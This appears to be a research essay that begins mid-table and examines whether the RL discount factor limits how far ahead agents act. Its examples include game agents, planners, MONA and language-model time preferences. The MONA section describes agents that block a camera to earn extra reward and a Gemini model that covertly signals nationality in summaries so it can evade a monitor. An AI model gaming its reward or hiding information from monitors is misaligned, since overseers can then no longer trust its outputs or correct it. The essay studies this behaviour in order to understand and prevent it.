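| 1 | 5.2 | 86% | 9.7 | 97% |

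On the first problem, a planner that looked only one step ahead made about two inspections and picked the best option 62% of the time. With gamma at 0.95 or below, the information-seeking planner did no better. On the diagnosis problem, it still planned ahead to some extent, running about three times as many tests as the one-step planner. The reward-only planner changed much less, diagnosing correctly 88% to 90% of the time at every gamma.

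The reward lost by waiting may explain the result better than Cooper and Velasquez's view that a low gamma shortened the horizon below the number of observations the planner needed. A gamma of 0.95 has a discount horizon of 20 steps, and the patient planner needed only about five inspections. At a gamma of 0.9, waiting one more step reduces a reward of 10 to 9, so an inspection with a penalty of 0.5 reduces the agent's return by up to 1.5 in total. At 0.99, the total reduction is up to 0.6. An agent can therefore act more short-sightedly than its discount horizon suggests when its options are close in value.

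These planners add up discounted rewards step by step. Their results apply to a brain-like AGI that plans the same way, but they are only weak evidence about one that gives a whole plan a single score.

### The best gamma depends on the task

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* compared ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, in agents that had no world model and learned the value of each action in each position on a grid. When 40 small rewards were scattered over the grid, agents with a discount horizon of 16 or 32 steps did best. In another task, a jackpot of 36 points disappeared after 2,116 steps, while eight small rewards stayed in place. A discount horizon of 128 steps worked best in this task, and agents with horizons below 32 or above 128 did much worse.

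The researchers scored the agents on total undiscounted reward, so a more patient agent should in principle have done at least as well as a less patient one. But longer horizons made learning harder.

Another agent had one critic for each discount factor and a small network that learned how much to rely on each critic. It relied mostly on impatient critics when the rewards were scattered. It learned to reach the jackpot in all of its runs, including some where an ordinary agent with the same gamma failed. In about half of the runs, though, it gave most weight to discount factors that had worked badly on their own. This agent resembles the populations of dopamine cells with different discount factors. To make it look less far ahead, programmers would have to remove the patient critics, because it has no single gamma to lower.

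### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

OpenAI used the discount factor, gamma, to control how far ahead OpenAI Five looked. Its 2018 announcement of the system described raising gamma from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This lengthened the delay at which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to about five minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a higher gamma of 1 − 1/6,300, or about 0.99984, which was meant to favour destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as kills. Each step lasted about 0.13 seconds, so the discount horizon was 14 minutes,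 while games averaged 40 minutes.

The change in gamma greatly affects the weight of distant rewards. The reward for a tower that will fall in ten minutes keeps about 0.01% of its weight when gamma is 0.998 and 48% when it is 0.99984.

OpenAI Five learned from stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so its critic had to carry the value of later rewards back from each stretch to the one before. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* reports signs that the system was working towards subgoals minutes before it achieved them. Those minutes fall within the discount horizon, so this behaviour is consistent with gamma. But the designers improved much else during training, so the victories don't show how much the higher gamma contributed.

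### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and build tools in a large open world. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground. To mine one, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better pickaxe, and then find and smelt iron for a third. This takes experienced human players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second.

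*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent with a learned world model, an actor and a critic. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Its discount factor is 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. During training, it imagines 15 steps at a time, which is less than a second of play. When it acts, it follows its actor without planning ahead.

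At that gamma, a reward 20 minutes away keeps less than one part in 10^31 of its weight, so a reward for diamonds alone could hardly have taught DreamerV3 to cut wood. But the agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, starting with a log and ending with a diamond. The designers knew which items lead to a diamond and put that knowledge into the reward. DreamerV3 could therefore cut wood to earn the next point or two.

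Most of these milestones probably come about a minute apart, judging by the average times of Dreamer 4, DreamerV3's successor. At this gamma, a reward a minute away keeps about 3% of its weight, which is small but may be enough when there is no nearer reward.

The last gap, from making the iron pickaxe to finding a diamond, is much longer. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a paper on training another Minecraft agent, reports that people often take more than 10,000 actions to do this. A reward 10,000 steps away would keep about one part in 10^13 of its weight.

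Discounting is less severe when the agent can get lucky and find the reward early. Suppose each step of digging has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a diamond. The average wait is still 10,000 steps, but the expected discounted reward is now 3% of the full reward, because the agent sometimes finds a diamond within seconds. This could motivate a long search in an agent that cares only about the next minute or so. The same agent would have almost no reason to search if it knew that it couldn't find a diamond in the first five minutes.

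An agent that cares only about the next milestone can also make the one after it harder to reach. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* explains that the fastest way to get stone after making the wooden pickaxe is to dig straight down. This leaves behind the crafting table, which the player needs to make the stone pickaxe.

Gamma and the milestones don't fully explain how far an agent gets. Hafner and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, a standard learning method, using the same gamma as DreamerV3. After the same amount of play, PPO averaged 5.1 points per episode and DreamerV3 averaged 9.1. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond during training, and no PPO agent did. Both methods weighted later rewards identically, so the difference came from how well the agents learned. Even DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes by the end of training.

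These results don't show that DreamerV3 cared about diamonds when it cut its first log. An experimenter could test this by removing the reward for diamonds and seeing whether the agent still cut wood. It probably would, because it also earns a point for the log.

### A list of instructions

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, kept gamma at 0.997 for Dreamer 4 but changed almost everything else. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its own world model. In tests in the real game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, after an average of 20.7 minutes.

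The researchers trained Dreamer 4 on 20 separate tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stick. During the test, it received its tasks one at a time from a fixed list of 25 entries, which begins with mining ten logs and ends with mining diamonds. It received the next task once it had done the current one the required number of times. Dreamer 4 therefore never had to decide that a log was worth collecting for the sake of a diamond, because people had already decided that when they wrote the list.

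Comparisons between versions of the agent show how much the list helped. A version that only imitated human play, without being told its current task, made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes. Adding task instructions raised this to 16.9%, and reinforcement learning inside the world model raised it further to 29%.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, but it completed the last and longest task, getting a diamond, in only about one in forty of those. The short discount horizon could explain this drop, but diamonds are also hard to find and the agent can die while looking.

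The Dreamer systems are the closest of these agents in design to a brain-like AGI, because they combine a learned world model, an actor and a TD-trained critic. However, their critics rate the current situation rather than a plan the agent is considering. DreamerV3's memory could in principle hold something like "I'm looking for diamonds", which would give its critic a temporally extended concept, but the experiments didn't test for this. We also can't expect a brain-like AGI to come with a list of the right steps, so it would have to work them out and find them worth taking.

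### One-step agents with a far-sighted overseer

The training method MONA shortens the discount horizon further than Dreamer does, to a single step. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes in to earn two rewards.

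The researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent optimized, from 1 to 50. They also added approval from a simulated overseer, which rated each situation by its long-run value if the agent does the task as intended. With accurate approval, the one-step agent learned to push in one box, while agents that optimized over more steps tended to block the camera. Without approval, agents with very short horizons couldn't learn the task, so the foresight must have come from the overseer's approval.

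Another experiment used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers set the correct answers to match the applicant's nationality every time, but the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

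Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to exceed that limit by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, where the reward for the decision didn't affect how the model learned to write summaries, the model scored about 0.4 and didn't use nationality.

The hints came back when the researchers had a second, fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The first model was still optimizing only one step, with gamma effectively 0 in both versions, yet it learned to write summaries that would influence the later decision. The first model's effective horizon grew because its immediate reward now depended on a later outcome.

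A brain-like AGI would have no separate overseer unless its developers built one. Byrnes's Approval Reward would have a similar effect in people, but an imagined friend comes from the person's own world model, whereas the overseer in these experiments is independent of the agent. The loan experiment is relevant to any AGI whose reward includes a forecast or simulation, because lowering gamma wouldn't remove the foresight in that reward.

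### From near goals to far ones

Some agents learn to reach whatever goal they receive as an input. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether such an agent can train on nearby goals and then reach distant ones. They link this ability to planning invariance, which means that the agent takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the route. For example, a driver going from Paris to Rome by way of Lyon leaves Paris by the same road as someone going only to Lyon.

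Myers and colleagues prove that both properties are possible under certain assumptions. If an agent has planning invariance and can reach nearby goals, it should be able to reach goals at any distance.

The discount factor matters less here because the agent has only one goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a route that is two steps shorter is worth about 23% more, whether the routes take 10 and 12 steps or 100 and 102. The shorter route always has the higher value, however small both values become. An agent that learned distances directly could compare routes to a far goal without telling two tiny numbers apart.

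However, the agent doesn't choose its goals. If it had to choose between a small reward now and a large one at the end of the 100-step route, a gamma of 0.9 would still make it take the small one. Generalizing from near goals to far ones lets an agent reach distant goals without making it care about distant outcomes.

This kind of generalization would still matter for a brain-like AGI. In Byrnes's account, the critic has to rate fifteen-year plans after experience with much shorter ones, and an actor with the same limited experience has to carry them out. The results suggest that carrying out such plans could be easier than it sounds, but they don't show how a critic would value them.

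### Selection outside the learner

A learner with a gamma of 0 can become far-sighted if another process selects learners by their long-run results. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In a simple test, the learner repeatedly chose between an action that gave a larger immediate reward and one that gave a smaller immediate reward but improved the next one. A learner that cared only about its current reward should always have taken the first.

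The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. In some experiments, the learners began choosing the second action. Population-based training compared the rewards learners collected over many steps, so it favoured those whose actions happened to increase their own later rewards.

Suppose the patient action lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next one by 3. In the long run, a learner that always takes this action earns 2 more per step than one that never does. Neither learner's updates take the next reward into account, but after several rounds of copying, most of the population will take the patient action.

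Krueger and colleagues found that repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment was a partial remedy. The benefits of a patient action then went to a different learner, so selection no longer favoured that action. They also found that an ordinary learning method sometimes chose the patient action even with a gamma of 0 and no outer process, so an immediate-reward objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

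Developers of a brain-like AGI could create the same pressure unintentionally. If they trained many versions with a low gamma and kept the one whose company made the most money over a year, they would be selecting for concern about how the whole year turns out. The effect would be weaker with only a few versions, and it would occur only if some versions already looked further ahead than others.

### Horizons compared

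| Agent | Gamma | Discount horizon | How far ahead it acted | What carried its foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking planner, best-of-four problem | 0.9 | 10 steps | About 2 inspections before choosing | Search with a correct world model |
| Same planner | 0.99 | 100 steps | About 5 inspections before choosing | Search with a correct world model |
| OpenAI Five | 0.99984 | 6,300 steps (14 minutes) | Subgoals minutes ahead | A critic with a high gamma |
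| DreamerV3 | 0.997 | 333 steps (17 seconds) | Diamonds, in episodes of up to 30 minutes | Milestone rewards |
| Dreamer 4 | 0.997 | 333 steps (17 seconds) | Diamonds after about 21 minutes | A list of tasks written by people |
| MONA in the grid world | 0 | 1 step | A whole task of several steps | The overseer's approval |
| Krueger and colleagues' learners | 0 | 1 step | The next reward | In some experiments, selection by an outer process |

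### Language models

Language models don't fit neatly into the table. They first learn to predict human text, which involves no reward and no gamma. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each token is usually one step, and in the simplest case the model gets a single score at the end of its answer. With gamma at 0.99, the first token of a 10,000-token answer would get almost no credit for a good result, so developers commonly set gamma to 1.

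Some methods have no discount factor. GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model answer the same question several times. In its basic form, every token in an answer gets the same credit, based on how that answer's score compares with the others.

Training of this kind gives full weight to everything up to the final score and none to anything after it, which is the "episodic myopia" that *IID vs Myopia* describes. An episode lasts seconds when the task is a short answer and may last hours when it is a large programming project. The episode's length does not determine how the model will treat a question about next year.

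In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues offered language models a choice between $1,000 immediately and other amounts after delays of one month to five years. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, much as people's choices do. The curve tended to fit more capable models better.

A model that applied its training gamma of 1 to these choices would prefer $1,001 in five years to $1,000 now, but GPT-4o didn't. Discounting money doesn't imply caring less about the future, though. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to $1,276 in five years, so even someone who cares equally about all times should prefer $1,000 now to anything less than $1,276 then. The shape of the discount curve is better evidence than its steepness, because a constant interest rate could make the curve steep but would still give it a fixed gamma.

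The wording of a question can also affect how patient a model is. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both less patient than people. The models were more patient when the questions were in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense to talk about the future. Translating a question changes neither the model's training nor the delay on offer, so a fixed discount factor can't explain the difference.

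The most likely explanation is that the models learned these patterns from human writing. The models also only stated a preference, and didn't have to wait for the money or give anything up. An agent might say it would wait a year for a larger sum and still take shortcuts in its work. Byrnes doesn't count language models as brain-like AGI because they rely heavily on imitation, so their answers are weak evidence about how such an AGI would value the future.

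### What METR's time horizon measures

The research organisation METR publishes a widely cited "time horizon" for AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.

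This measures competence and has no direct connection with gamma or with how far ahead a model cares. The hours are human working time, and the model may finish in minutes. To succeed, the model has to keep track of a long series of steps until the task ends, but it needn't care what happens to the software next month.

Conversely, a model might accept a worse result today to get a better one in ten years and still fail at any task longer than a few minutes. To measure its effective horizon, a researcher could keep the task the same and change only a consequence that comes after it. For example, the researcher could tell the model in one version that its code will run for a week, and in another that hospitals will rely on it for ten years. If the model worked more carefully in the second version, that would suggest it cares about the later outcome, although it might just be imitating how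 people write code for hospitals.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

None of these experiments varies gamma in an agent whose critic gives each whole plan a single score, and apparently no other published experiment does either. Cooper and Velasquez varied gamma in planners that add up rewards step by step. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps their agent optimized, but the approval scores were for each step's result, and the horizon was a sharp cut-off with no discounting before it.

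A small experiment could test whether the discount factor sets how far ahead an agent cares. The agent could learn in a simple world where, before starting each plan, it describes the plan to its critic using labels such as "getting a diamond" that stay active until the plan succeeds or fails. Researchers would train copies of the agent with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on plans of up to 100 steps, then offer them plans of 10,000 steps and change only the reward at the end.

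If gamma limits foresight even in this kind of agent, the copy with a gamma of 0.9 should ignore the change and the copy with 0.999 should be the most likely to respond. If Byrnes is right, all three should respond, at least at first. The researchers could then let the agents keep learning during the long plans, to see whether those with a low gamma lose interest before they finish. They would also need to run the experiment twice, with and without the delay in the plan's description, because a critic given the delay can learn to discount for it.
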